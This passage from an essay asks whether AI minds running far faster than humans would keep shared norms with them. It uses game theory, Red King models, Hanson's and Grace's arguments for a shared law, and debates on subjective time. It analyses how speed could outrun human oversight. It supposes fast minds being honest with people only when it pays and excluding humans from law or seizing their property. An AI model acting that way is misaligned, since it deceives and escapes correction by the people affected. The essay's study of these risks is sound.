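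Fast minds could not quickly correct mistakes that only people can detect. Suppose minds at *s* = 1,000 change how a city shares out its electricity one evening, and the change leaves some flats without heating. If the first complaints come in eight hours later, eleven months will have passed for the fast minds, and they may have made many other decisions that depend on the first. They might put everything right within seconds of learning about the problem, but they can't learn about it until someone has been cold and complained.

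The number of decisions is a problem too. Suppose that a fast society makes *r* important changes to its rules per subjective year, and that people can examine *h* changes per clock year. Then

share of changes that people can examine = *h* / (*s* × *r*)

up to a maximum of 100%. The table uses invented figures, with *r* = 10 and *h* = 500. Its last column assumes that 20 of the year's changes are harmful to people and that people choose at random which ones to examine.

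| Speedup factor | Changes per clock year | Share that people can examine | Chance of examining at least one of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 million | 0.005% | 0.1% |

In practice, people would use complaints to find the worst cases rather than choosing at random, and they could ignore changes that affected only machines. They would do worse than the table suggests if the harm was slow to appear or came from many changes that each looked harmless.

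Deutsch's usual reply to the worry about speed depends on people getting brain extensions in time. He gave a better reply when answering a different question. Harris had said that we rely on experts because nobody has time to check everyone's work. Deutsch agreed, and explained that relying on a doctor's advice means assuming that the process behind it corrected errors roughly as he would have if he had been present at every stage. He makes the same assumption about aircraft maintenance when he flies.

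People could trust the moral reasoning of fast minds in the same way, without following every argument, if they had good reason to believe that the process was sound. This makes the problem much more manageable. But Deutsch also called his theory about the doctor fragile, meaning that he would readily change it if he thought the profession was making widespread errors. Patients can compare doctors and notice when they don't recover, and doctors are sometimes patients themselves. Fast minds would never be slow, so if their process had a blind spot about what being slow is like, their own group would be unlikely to find it.

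How well people can check a process from outside also depends on the subject. AI agents can write a proof far too long for anyone to read, and a fairly simple program can confirm that every step follows, so mathematicians can accept the machine-made proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without following it themselves. No such program exists for moral arguments, and it is hard to see how one could exist while people disagree about the starting points.

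Even a sound process can leave people out. In Du and colleagues' study, software agents sometimes settled a matter before the person working with them had answered. An open-minded group could just as easily exclude people from its moral arguments by continuing without waiting for their replies.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Popper's test and Deutsch's argument both depend on having another chance after an error. Voters can remove a bad government because they are still there on election day, but some errors leave nobody to correct them.

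Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from a jar. Most are white and do no great harm, but a black ball would destroy the civilisation that drew it. If every draw carries a 1% risk of a black ball, the chance of surviving 100 draws is 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%. A society that drew a thousand times faster would face the same odds in a thousandth of the time.

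Deutsch told Patel that the risk falls over time, because every white ball reduces the number of black ones. His example of how knowledge protects us is an asteroid ten kilometres wide heading for Earth. For most of human history it would have killed everyone, and now, he says, it would just mean higher taxes. A risk that falls in this way can leave good odds of survival. If it is 1% on the first draw, half of that on the second, a third on the third and so on, the chance of surviving a million draws is about 87%.

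That reply works only if protection arrives as quickly as danger. Fast minds could work out how to make a new pathogen and a vaccine against it within the same second of clock time, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to patients. If people have to build the defences at human speed, fast minds could make a million draws before the protection against the first was ready.

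Deutsch allows for delaying some discoveries. Patel asked him about research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Deutsch did not want to stop the research, but he said it might be reasonable to make the laboratories more secure first, because any research involves deciding which knowledge to look for first. He agreed that a pause could be reasonable in principle, though he was very suspicious of making every laboratory stop until it met some standard. By the same reasoning, fast minds could accept that certain steps should wait until people have had time to object, without giving up their freedom to think about those steps.

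At the start of his conversation with Harris, Deutsch said that "nothing is guaranteed", including the survival of our species, and he told Patel that the very next ball could be the black one. But he denies that AGIs would add a new kind of danger. In the interview *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* (February 2026), he still held that they would pose no greater risk than humans. Even if he is right about the kind of danger, a difference in speed could make it larger, because people would have less time to notice each mistake before it was too late to correct.

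### Values that come from competition

Millidge describes a different way to reach common values, which does not require anyone to care about the truth. He starts from the gloomy prediction that competition among trillions of AIs would eventually remove every value except the desire for more resources, because any value that did not help an AI gain resources would put it at a disadvantage.

Millidge replies that human values came out of exactly this kind of competition. A group whose members help one another can usually beat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured creatures capable of affection and friendship. Anger leads members to punish cheats, and envy helps stop any one member from becoming too powerful. Cultures later turned these drives into general rules, such as the rule against stealing. He suspects that a society of AIs might arrive at similar values, perhaps including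 some version of liberalism, for similar reasons.

He says this happens only under certain conditions, and at least four of the six he lists look very different between a fast mind and a person than between two fast minds.

| Condition | Two fast minds at *s* = 1,000 | A fast mind at *s* = 1,000 and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Possible | The fast mind can do 11 months of thinking while the person sleeps |
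| Memory and reputation | Frequent dealings and exact records | Dealings are rare from the fast mind's point of view |
| Good communication | They may be able to exchange their thoughts directly | They have to use language, at the person's pace |
| Too little computing power to work out every case | Each faces a rival that can think just as far ahead | The fast mind has 17 hours to think in each of the person's minutes |

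The last condition is the least obvious. Millidge thinks that we have moral rules partly because it would take too much thought to work out, every time, whether stealing would benefit us. A rule against stealing is a shortcut that is nearly always right. Two fast minds would still need shortcuts with each other. But a fast mind dealing with a person might have time to work through all the likely consequences of a theft before the person finished a sentence, so it would not need the rule. It could then be scrupulously honest with other fast minds while calculating, case by case, whether honesty with people was to its advantage.

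The trust that develops among AIs need not include humans. Our own record is discouraging. Although people have become very good at cooperating with one another, this has done little for the chickens to which Harris compared us. Companies have reputations and keep contracts, but with parties that can sign contracts and sue.

Millidge describes people as sitting on the sidelines because they can't communicate as fast as AIs. He hopes that brain implants will let them take part, but says that he has no good answers yet. His most useful suggestion is that if most AIs cared about people, they would have good reason to join forces against one that did not. Even an AI more powerful than any other single AI could be weaker than all the others together. Dalrymple has similar hopes. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he no longer thinks global coordination on safe AI is plausible, and asks whether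 well-disposed AIs could recognise shared ideas of the good and form defensive coalitions.

Such an alliance would protect people only if many of its members already valued people, and competition alone does not explain why they would. Competition can explain why an AI would deal honestly with people while they controlled something useful to it, such as land or power stations. But an AI that kept its promises to people only to avoid retaliation would stop once nobody could retaliate.

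## Whether norms can be enforced across a gap in speed

Fear of retaliation keeps people honest only if they care enough about what they would lose later. A fast mind might experience years before any retaliation arrived, so the threat might mean little to it. Game theorists have worked out how much the future has to matter for cooperation to last, and their calculation can be extended to include speed.

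### When honesty pays

Bicchieri's norm followers cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because they prefer to, provided they expect the same of others. Players who care only about payoffs may cooperate too, if they expect to meet again. The usual textbook payoffs for each round are:

- *T* = 5 for cheating a partner who cooperates
- *R* = 3 for each player if both cooperate
- *P* = 1 for each player if both cheat
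- *S* = 0 for cooperating with a cheat

Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. The discount factor, δ, is how much a gain in the next round is worth compared with the same gain now, from 0 to 1. A gain two rounds away is worth δ<sup>2</sup> as much, and so on. A player who always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ<sup>2</sup> + …, which adds up to *R* / (1 − δ). A player who cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

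*R* / (1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Whether cooperation can last therefore depends on the less patient player, who must value the next round at least half as much as this one.

If players never forgave, one misunderstanding would end cooperation for good. Milder threats deter only more patient players. If the players go back to cooperating after two rounds of punishment, the threat works only when the discount factor is at least 0.62, and a single round deters only a player who doesn't discount the future at all.

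### Patience and speed

Suppose a person and a fast mind meet once a day, and the fast mind discounts the future by 3% per subjective year. A day lasts *s* / 365 of its years, so its discount factor from one meeting to the next is

δ = e<sup>−0.03 × *s* / 365</sup>

| Speedup factor | Subjective time between meetings | Discount factor | Does cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 0.9999 | Yes |
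| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 0.92 | Yes |
| 8,400 | 23 years | 0.50 | Only just |
| 10,000 | 27 years | 0.44 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | Almost 0 | No |

At this rate a gain loses half its value in 23 subjective years, so the next meeting has to come sooner than that. One meeting every eight days would be enough at *s* = 1,000, but at *s* = 1,000,000 the two would have to meet every twelve minutes, day and night.

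If the fast mind instead discounts by 3% per clock year, its discount factor is 0.9999 at every speed. Whether speed matters therefore depends on which kind of time the mind uses for discounting.

There are several reasons to discount the future, and speed affects them differently. One is impatience, which a machine need not have, though its designers might give it some by accident. Developers who use reinforcement learning often discount rewards by a fixed percentage per step. If an agent learned to value the future that way and then ran on faster hardware, more steps would lie between today and tomorrow, and it would care less about tomorrow.

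Another reason to discount future meetings is that the dealings might end. The chance of a power cut, a new law or replacement by a newer model depends mostly on how much clock time passes. A 1% daily chance of such an ending lowers the discount factor for daily meetings to 0.99, whatever the value of *s*. But some risks would arrive faster in a fast society. For example, a rival machine might invent something overnight that made the person's goods worthless.

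A gain now is also worth more than a gain later if the owner can invest it. If the two sides meet daily, a discount factor of 0.5 means that the fast mind could double its money in a day. That seems unlikely while investments depend on building things, which stays slow, but less unlikely if fast minds mostly trade ideas and software with one another.

Finally, a mind that keeps learning may stop wanting what it wants now. Few people would give up much today for something they expect to want in 2,700 years.

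Clock time seems the better assumption for a machine that has stable goals and can pause between meetings, as most of today's models can. Subjective time fits Harris's teenagers better, because they never stop thinking and compete with one another. So designers who want a machine to keep its promises to people might achieve more by changing how it values the future than by slowing it down.

### Cheating that goes unnoticed

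So far the victim has noticed the cheating at once. If it takes *k* rounds to notice, the cheat collects 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after that. Cooperating is then at least as good if

*R* / (1 − δ) ≥ *T*(1 − δ<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − δ) + δ<sup>*k*</sup>*P* / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*) = 0.5

With a discount factor of 0.99 per round, *k* can be as high as 68. If the rounds are a day apart, the victim has nearly ten weeks to notice.

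How well the threat of retaliation deters a fast mind from cheating depends on the total time before retaliation, measured in whichever kind of time that mind uses to discount. Packing thousands of rounds into a day doesn't weaken the threat, because the mind discounts less from one round to the next when rounds are closer together, and the two effects cancel out.

| Speedup factor | Longest safe delay, discounting 3% per subjective year | Longest safe delay, discounting 3% per clock year |
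|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 years | 23 years |
| 1,000 | 8.4 days | 23 years |
| 1,000,000 | 12 minutes | 23 years |

The tenants who lost their heating one evening complained eight hours later. That would have been fast enough to deter a landlord at *s* = 1,000, but about forty times too slow at *s* = 1,000,000.

Harsher penalties help surprisingly little. Suppose a cheat loses 20 in every later round instead of gaining 1. The threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.08, but at *s* = 1,000,000 this extends the safe delay only from 12 minutes to 44. If detection takes a day, deterring a mind of that speed from cheating to gain 2 would require a loss of about 10<sup>36</sup> in each later round.

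Detecting violations sooner is more promising, and simple rules would make that easier. Anyone can check whether a machine delivered a certain amount of electricity by noon, but finding out whether it dealt fairly with its customers could take months. Other fast minds could also monitor the machine and report violations within seconds. People would then depend on those minds being willing to act on their behalf, which is also the weak point in Millidge's hope for an alliance of AIs that care about people.

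A fast mind would have little trouble enforcing norms on a person. It would quickly notice if the person cheated it, and the person, who cares almost as much about tomorrow as about today, would have good reason to behave. Without some outside help, the same rule would therefore constrain people more than machines.

### Trading now for later

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, found that two players with different discount factors can both gain by trading payoffs across time. The less patient player takes more at the start, and the more patient one takes more later.

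Suppose a power station produces 100 units of electricity a year for two years. A person discounts by 3% per clock year, and a mind at *s* = 1,000 discounts by 3% per subjective year, so next year's electricity is worth practically nothing to it. If they split each year's output evenly, the person's share is worth 98.5 units today and the fast mind's is worth 50. Both do better if the fast mind takes 95 units this year and the person takes the remaining 5 plus everything next year. The person's share is then worth 102 units and the fast mind's is worth 95.

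The difficulty comes in the second year, when the fast mind has already used its electricity and must go a thousand subjective years without more to keep the agreement. Lehrer and Pauzner showed that this kind of problem persists when both players are patient. Many plans that would give each player at least as much as it could secure alone are still not equilibria, because at some point one player would do better by breaking them.

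People seem to find these trades fairly easily. In the experiments in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, even small differences in patience significantly reduced failures to coordinate, because they settled who should get the higher payoff first. When the differences were large, the impatient player typically took the higher payoff for the first two or three rounds and the patient player took it after that.

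But these were coordination games, in which both players lose if one refuses to match the other's choice. The agreements more or less enforced themselves, as Sweden's change to driving on the right did. An agreement about electricity would not enforce itself, so a person would be wise to ask for payment early, even at a worse price.

### When the slower side gains

Being unable to adapt can be an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will usually win, because only the other driver can then prevent a crash.

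Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found something similar in evolution. When two species benefit each other, the slower-evolving one is likely to get more than its share of the gains. Because it can't change quickly, it is in effect committed to its threats. Biologists often expect the opposite, that the faster-evolving species will do better. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is.

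*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of the model in which members of each species either hold out for the larger share or give way. The payoffs are the same for both species.

| | Partner gives way | Partner holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out | 2 | 0 |
| Give way | *k* | 1 |

Here *k* is what each gets if both give way, and it can be anything from 0 up to 2. If a share *y* of the other species holds out, holding out earns 2(1 − *y*) on average and giving way earns *k*(1 − *y*) + *y*. The two are equal at

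*y* = (2 − *k*) / (3 − *k*)

If *k* is 1.5, this comes to one third. At most starting points, more than a third of each species is holding out, so giving way is the better strategy and both species begin to move towards it. The faster species mostly gives way before the slower one does. Holding out then becomes the better strategy for the slower species, which ends up with 2 while the faster one gets 1.

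If *k* is 0.5, the break-even share is 60%, and the result reverses. Fewer than 60% are usually holding out at the start, so both species move towards holding out. The faster one gets there first, and the slower one has to give way. In general, slowness helps when *k* is above 1 and hurts when it is below 1.

The model assumes infinitely large populations, no mutations, and players who do not look ahead. Strategies spread in proportion to their current success. Veller and colleagues used finite populations instead and separated the factors that can speed up evolution. Shorter generations are the closest match to a higher speedup factor, because the same steps happen more often in clock time. In the short run, shorter generations had the effects just described. In the long run, after rare mutations had moved the populations between the two outcomes many times, generation time did not affect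 which population did better.

How strongly a species responded to payoff differences still mattered in the long run, but the effect reversed. The less responsive species now did better when *k* was small, and the more responsive one did better when *k* was large. These long-run results assume that mutations are very rare and that the species differ in only one respect at a time.

Veller and colleagues found that where one side can gain only at the other's expense, as with parasites and their hosts, faster evolution helped a species in the long run, whatever made it faster. A slow party should therefore expect no advantage from being slow in a dispute where there is nothing to gain from agreement.

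Other changes to the model also reverse the result. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) made one species evolve eight times more slowly than the other. The faster species got the larger share when there was no reward for cooperating, but the slower one did when the reward was above a certain size. A slow species also did well when each of its members dealt with many fast partners, but not when there were many on both sides. In *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, Gokhale (2013) also notes that the slower side's advantage may disappear when more than two players interact at a time.

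### Groups that learn too quickly

The same thing can happen between groups of people, as Bruner first showed in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*. Members of a small group often meet members of a large one, while members of the large group rarely meet members of the small one. The minority therefore learns faster how to deal with the majority, and in many cases it learns to accept less, even without prejudice or any difference in ability.

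O'Connor (2017) tested this in *The Cultural Red King Effect* with simulated agents who divide a resource of 10 units. Each agent demands a low, medium or high amount, and if the two demands add up to more than 10, neither agent gets anything. The agents don't imitate one another; they keep separate memories of the two groups and choose the amount that would have done best against the last several demands they remember.

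In one set of 10,000 runs, 20 agents could each hold ten memories of each group and could demand 4.5, 5 or 5.5. With 18 agents in the majority and two in the minority, each minority agent meets the other group nine times as often as each majority agent does. The larger the majority, the more often it ended up with 5.5 and the minority with 4.5, until this outcome was nearly certain.

The effect of learning quickly depends on how much the low demand earns. Against partners who choose at random, a demand for 4.5 always succeeds, while a demand for 5.5 succeeds a third of the time and earns 1.8 on average. Fast learners soon settle for 4.5, and slow learners then learn that they can ask for more. If the demands are 2, 5 and 8, the low one earns 2 and the high one earns 2.7 on average, so fast learners are more likely to become demanding. O'Connor found that the minority had a small advantage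 in this case, although an even split was the most common result.

This small advantage became a disadvantage when O'Connor made the agents averse to risk, or made them likely to start with a high demand towards strangers. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a majority of 90%, this tendency to start high raised the majority's chance of getting the larger share from about 20% to 85%.

These results do not necessarily mean that fast machines would get the worse bargains, because the agents in the model learn only from meetings, and people set the pace of those. A fast mind would have more time to think about each meeting with a person, but it would not have more meetings. An AGI that talked to a thousand people at once would have more, and like a minority it might adapt to people before they adapted to it. If machines greatly outnumbered people, people would be the ones constantly adapting.

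Memory matters as well as speed. O'Connor describes an earlier proof by the economist Peyton Young that, in a similar model, the group with the shorter memory gets the worse deal because a few unusual encounters can change its behaviour. Machines with complete records could be fast without being so easily swayed by a few encounters.

The models' agents are also much less clever than people or AGIs. They react to the past and never work out that holding firm would benefit them. A fast mind could notice the pattern and decide not to adapt, or commit itself to holding firm by running a program that people could read and nobody could change.

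There is some evidence of the effect in people. In 14 laboratory trials with 112 participants, members of minority groups ended up with fewer resources. But *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution* (2022) argues that the models don't get strong support from the experiments so far, from their resemblance to real societies, or from their use in showing how discrimination could arise. No experiments have tested a speed gap of a thousandfold or more. The Red King results are best taken as a reason to doubt that the faster side always wins a bargain.

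### Hanson's case for a shared law

All of these models treat humans and machines as two sides. Hanson thinks humans would be safer as one group among many under a common law. In *Prefer law to values*, he describes a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, which he thought was the wrong thing to worry about.

He suggests that if you had to leave your country and choose another, you would want people you liked, work that paid, cheap goods, and protection from theft and violence, and would hardly choose by looking up the inhabitants' answers to the World Values Survey. The same considerations apply to immigrants, and he thinks they apply to robots.

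As long as robots are not much more capable than people, he would want them to be as capable as possible and to settle disputes by law, because they would make productive partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people would be more like retirees choosing where to live. They would have few skills to sell, so they would need their neighbours to respect their property.

Hanson argues that robots would respect our property rights because they would need property law themselves. If they use the same law to keep the peace with us and among themselves, they can't easily abandon it in one case without damaging it in the other. People could then live off their investments in a world they no longer understood, and the robots would not have to share our values or even like us.

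This argument is attractive for a society with a large gap in speed, because fast minds would enforce the law against one another at their own pace, and people would benefit without having to detect every breach in twelve minutes. The argument would also explain what the stronger party gains by treating the weaker one well, a question Vinge left open.

One reader of Hanson's post asked why, if we could build robots to value obeying the law, we wouldn't also give them our other values. Hanson's argument doesn't rule this out. But obedience to law is easier to check than good values, especially for people who didn't build the machine, and shared law would still help if the attempt to give the machine good values failed.

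#### Why majorities don't usually rob minorities

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace describes a kind of law that protects the weak from the strongest coalition, which would otherwise take what it wants. The members of a very large group commit in advance to side with whoever is attacked, so even a strong attacker faces a much stronger opponent.

A majority could still agree to ignore the law and rob some minority. Grace gives two reasons why this is difficult, neither of which depends on human kindness. Anyone who proposes the plan risks punishment before enough others have joined, and those who join have reason to fear that the method will be used on them next if it works. Hanson makes the same point in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, where he quotes his 1994 essay on what would stop short people from killing all the tall people tonight. His answer is that short people know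 blond people might be next, and that some of their best friends are tall.

Hanson therefore wants machines to live and work among people, use the same banks and courts, and grow powerful gradually. He thinks well-integrated robots would have no more reason to exterminate us than we have to exterminate retirees, even though we could divide up the retirees' savings.

#### Writing humans out of the law

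But fast minds could keep the law and change who it covers. Slave-owning societies maintained elaborate laws of property and contract for free people while denying those rights to slaves. Hanson concedes that newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the law that had protected its earlier inhabitants.

The fear of being excluded next is weakest where there is an obvious place to stop. Grace calls this a Schelling point, a choice that people can expect one another to make without discussing it. If machines excluded left-handed robots from the law, the other robots would wonder who was next, but excluding biological humans might look like a special case. Grace therefore thinks it would be terrible to start with separate laws for humans and machines, and hopes for a great variety of robots and human-machine mixtures that would blur the line between the two.

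If every machine ran at least a thousand times faster than any person, speed would clearly separate humans from machines. People would be safer in a society with minds at many speeds, such as the one Hanson describes, because a rule that excluded slow minds would also exclude retired emulations and slow copies running errands. Special rules that gave humans more time to answer would help them, but would also mark them as a separate group.

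Speed also weakens some of the protections Hanson expects from integration. He argues that a well-integrated group would hear early about a plan against it, retaliate against whoever proposed it, and suggest other victims instead. Fast minds could finish discussing such a plan while most people in a city slept, so people would hear about it early only if a machine woke them to warn them.

The conspirators would still have to fear other machines, which could hear of the plan and report it just as quickly. Grace's first reason therefore still holds despite the gap in speed, as long as many machines want to keep the law as it is. They might want this because they trade with people, care about them, or distrust the conspirators.

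Human history gives mixed evidence. Rich countries with strong legal systems mostly leave their retirees' savings alone. But Grace points out that this may be due more to empathy than to law, and that unpopular minorities are a better test. She thinks these minorities usually fare much better than they would without law, though she hasn't looked into it extensively. One of Hanson's readers objected that attempts to exterminate whole groups have not been rare in the past 200 years. Hanson's theory partly answers this, since it holds that violence is more common between groups that live apart, but a large difference in speed would tend to keep groups apart.

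### When the fast party needs nobody

Players in the repeated game retaliate by refusing to cooperate any more, which works only if the cheat would be worse off without the cooperation. *P*, the fast mind's payoff once cooperation has broken down, could rise from 1 towards the 3 it gets by cooperating, perhaps because it finds other ways to get what people used to provide. The table keeps *T* at 5 and *s* at 1,000, with discounting of 3% per subjective year.

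| What the fast mind gets without cooperation (*P*) | Lowest discount factor at which it stays honest | Longest safe delay before retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 8.4 days |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4.9 days |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 2.7 days |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 14 hours |
| 3 or more | None | None |

In the last row, a mind would have no selfish reason to stay honest even if it valued the distant future as much as the present, so it wouldn't matter whether it discounted by clock time or subjective time. This is a more serious objection to shared norms than impatience, because a designer could remove impatience.

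Economists have a standard reason to think that *P* would stay below *R*. Even if one party is better at everything, both can gain when each concentrates on what it is comparatively good at. A fast mind's lead over people would be enormous in mathematics but much smaller in carrying furniture, because machinery limits the pace. The fast mind might therefore pay people to carry furniture.

But this compares trading with people only to leaving them alone, and a powerful party could also take what they own. Grace writes that, at first glance, it would do so if the property was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus anything the owner might produce with it. As machines get better at using land and electricity, they would gain more by taking these resources from the people who own them. A fast mind also loses time waiting for people, so it might stop dealing with them even when it could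 still gain a little from doing so.

The things people could still offer or withhold would mostly be physical, such as electricity. While people run the power stations, a faster mind loses more thinking in a one-hour power cut than a slower one does, so in that respect it depends on people more. That dependence lasts only until machines can build and guard their own power supply, which takes robots and factories as well as thought.

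Being much weaker doesn't always lead to disaster. We could wipe out honeybees but look after them because they pollinate crops, and we ignore most plankton. Animals whose forests we wanted for farmland fared worse. But bees and plankton don't share norms with us. Similarly, a fast society that found people useful or harmless might let them live well without giving them any say in its rules.

Grace replies that the objection from power assumes one powerful machine facing one person. A mind stronger than everyone else combined can ignore the law, and three minds that together matched everyone else could fairly easily take over. But if there are many powerful machines, each still has to worry about the others, and people's powerlessness may not matter much. On this view, the danger is that one machine, or one company's machines, will become far faster than all the others. A reader of *Prefer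 law to values* similarly concluded that a shared law would have to include effective ways to prevent the centralisation of power.

Fast minds may also have a selfish reason to support a rule that protects whoever is slowest, since even faster minds may come after them. A mind at *s* = 1,000 that expects others to reach *s* = 1,000,000 can expect to be a thousand times slower than the minds that could then rewrite the law. It would have reason to want the rule well established before they arrive. The fastest minds that physics allows would have no such reason, unless they expected to slow down.

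## How shared rules should count time

A law that covered both humans and fast machines would need to define a year. Prison terms, debts, patents, notice periods, terms of office and many promises run for a set time. Among people, it makes little difference whether that time is measured by the clock or by how much thinking fits into it, because everyone thinks at about the same speed. For a mind at *s* = 1,000, one year by the clock holds a thousand years of thinking at human speed.

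### A prison sentence and a notice period

Suppose a court sentences a fast mind to ten years in prison for fraud, perhaps served on a computer with no outside connection. Suppose the mind also has a rental contract with a thirty-day notice period.

| | Counting clock time | Counting the fast mind's subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year sentence | 10 years by the clock, 10,000 years for the mind | 3.7 days by the clock, 10 years for the mind |
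| 30-day notice | 30 days by the clock, 82 years for the mind | 43 minutes by the clock, 30 days for the mind |

Neither way of measuring the prison sentence looks right. A sentence measured by the clock would last, in the fraudster's subjective time, nearly as long as people have been farming. If the sentence is measured in subjective time instead, a fraudster who goes in on Monday morning is out by Friday, perhaps while the victims are still dealing with the fraud.

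The longer sentence would also deter less than it seems to. A mind that discounts the future by 3% per subjective year would weigh ten years in prison the same as losing 8.6 undiscounted years, and 10,000 years the same as losing 33. A sentence a thousand times longer would deter it only about four times as much.

For a notice period, it matters who is giving notice to whom. If a fast landlord could count in its own time, a human tenant would have 43 minutes to move out and could be asleep the whole time. If they count by the clock, the tenant gets the usual month and the landlord waits 82 subjective years for its flat. When the fast mind is the tenant, 43 minutes gives it a subjective month to think, but it may also need an answer from a person who can't reply that quickly.

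Public bodies have notice periods too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that the US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory meetings at least 15 calendar days ahead. This may partly explain why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. To a mind at *s* = 1,000, those 15 days would last 41 years.

For some rules, subjective time gives absurd results. A person who lent a fast mind £100 at 5% interest per subjective year could demand about 10<sup>23</sup> pounds one calendar year later. A twenty-year patent would expire in a week, probably before any factory had made the product. But if the patent ran on clock time, it would keep other fast minds from using the idea for 20,000 years of their time.

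### The principle of subjective time

Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a principle for some of these cases in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011). They imagine an emulation running a thousand times faster than the original brain. Somebody drops a coffee mug, and the emulation watches it fall slowly while finishing the morning newspaper and sending a few emails. One second by the clock is about 17 minutes for the emulation.

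They distinguish this from misjudging the time. Someone who thinks it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two has still lived through the missing hour and a quarter. A stimulant can make a person's thoughts race because the person spends less time on each one, but it probably doesn't make the brain's basic operations much faster.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what a four-year prison sentence should mean for a fast emulation. Four years by the clock might be thousands of years for the prisoner, while four subjective years might be over in a couple of days. They also ask whether, if a fast AI and a human are both in pain, we should help the AI first because it suffers for longer during each second of delay.

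Ordinary morality has no ready answer to how shared rules should count time, because human brains all run at much the same speed. Forbidding discrimination against minds because they run on silicon or because somebody designed them is not enough either. Under that rule, we would treat an emulation as we would treat a similar human in a similar situation, but no human has ever experienced thousands of years in four calendar years.

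"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, offers a principle of subjective rate of time. Under this principle, when the duration of an experience matters morally in itself, we should count how long it feels to the mind having it. The paper uses the principle as an illustration and does not argue for it.

The principle applies to pain, and to prison insofar as prison is unpleasant, but not directly to patents or notice periods, whose length matters mainly because of what people need to get done in the time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also warn against mistaking everyday rules for basic moral truths. "Ten years for fraud" is an everyday rule that suits creatures who live for about eighty years, and we may have to rewrite it for creatures with different lifespans.

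### Whether a faster mind experiences more

So far, subjective time has meant an amount of thinking, but the principle applies to fast machines only if it also means an amount of experience. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that a computer running the same computation in half the time produces just as much experience, of the same quality. If this is true, a mind at *s* = 1,000 that is in pain for one second of clock time suffers for about 17 subjective minutes.

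In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen sets out, then rejects, what many people find the most persuasive argument for counting subjective time rather than clock time. In the thought experiment, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers later use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times. One run takes decades and another takes less than an hour, but each goes through the same steps and feels the same from the inside. It seems to follow that each simulated Simone has an equally good life, so clock time cannot be what counts.

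Mogensen replies that whether two lives feel the same depends on which of their moments we compare. If we compare the two Simones ten minutes after each run begins, one may be a baby and the other a teenager. Their experiences match only if we pair moments by subjective time, which assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

If we instead allow any way of pairing the moments, we also run into trouble. Imagine two minds with no memory that feel the same steady pain, one for a second and the other for two. The longer pain is surely worse, yet we can pair each moment of the shorter pain with the moment twice as far into the longer one, and neither mind could tell the paired moments apart.

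Mogensen also finds nothing in felt duration that could make a pain worse. On one theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up compared with the events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour remembered a few seconds as about five minutes. But he sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the thoughts alongside it are faster.

Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that a faster mind has more of them. If there are unconscious gaps between frames, a faster mind might fill in the gaps and so be in pain for more of the time. That would limit how much worse the pain could get. If each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*, filling every gap makes the pain worse by a factor of

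1 + *y* / *x*

If the frames and gaps were equally long, the pain could at most double. It could become a million times worse only if we were unconscious for all but a millionth of our waking lives.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, defends the opposing view, that time should be counted as it is experienced. In its thought experiment, you take off a headset in an arcade and remember that your whole life so far was a game that lasted a few minutes. Few people would agree that their marriage, work and griefs had amounted to only a few minutes of life. The thesis admits that a player with false memories of a long life would feel the same after taking off the headset, so the feeling alone proves little.

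The thesis also argues that if every process in your brain slowed down, your experience would have to slow down too, because otherwise you would experience a conversation before it took place. This is a good argument that subjective time can differ from clock time, but Mogensen could accept it and still deny that subjective time determines how bad a pain is.

The case for subjective time seems stronger for a whole life than for a single pain. Mogensen's steady pain has no events in it, so its length is almost all there is to count. Simone's life has friendships, plans and disappointments, all within the one-hour run. Ten years in prison is more like a life than a steady pain, because the prisoner changes, misses things and makes plans that come to nothing. Counting a prison sentence in subjective time could therefore be right even if Mogensen is right about pain.

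None of this matters for a machine that has no experiences. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about computers that have experiences. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such computers are possible in principle and a 50% chance that somebody will have built one by 2050. The sample probably had too many people who already took the idea seriously. A machine with no experiences could still sign contracts and hold patents, so a shared law would have to count time for it, but no criminal sentence could be cruel to it.

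### Claims to resources and votes

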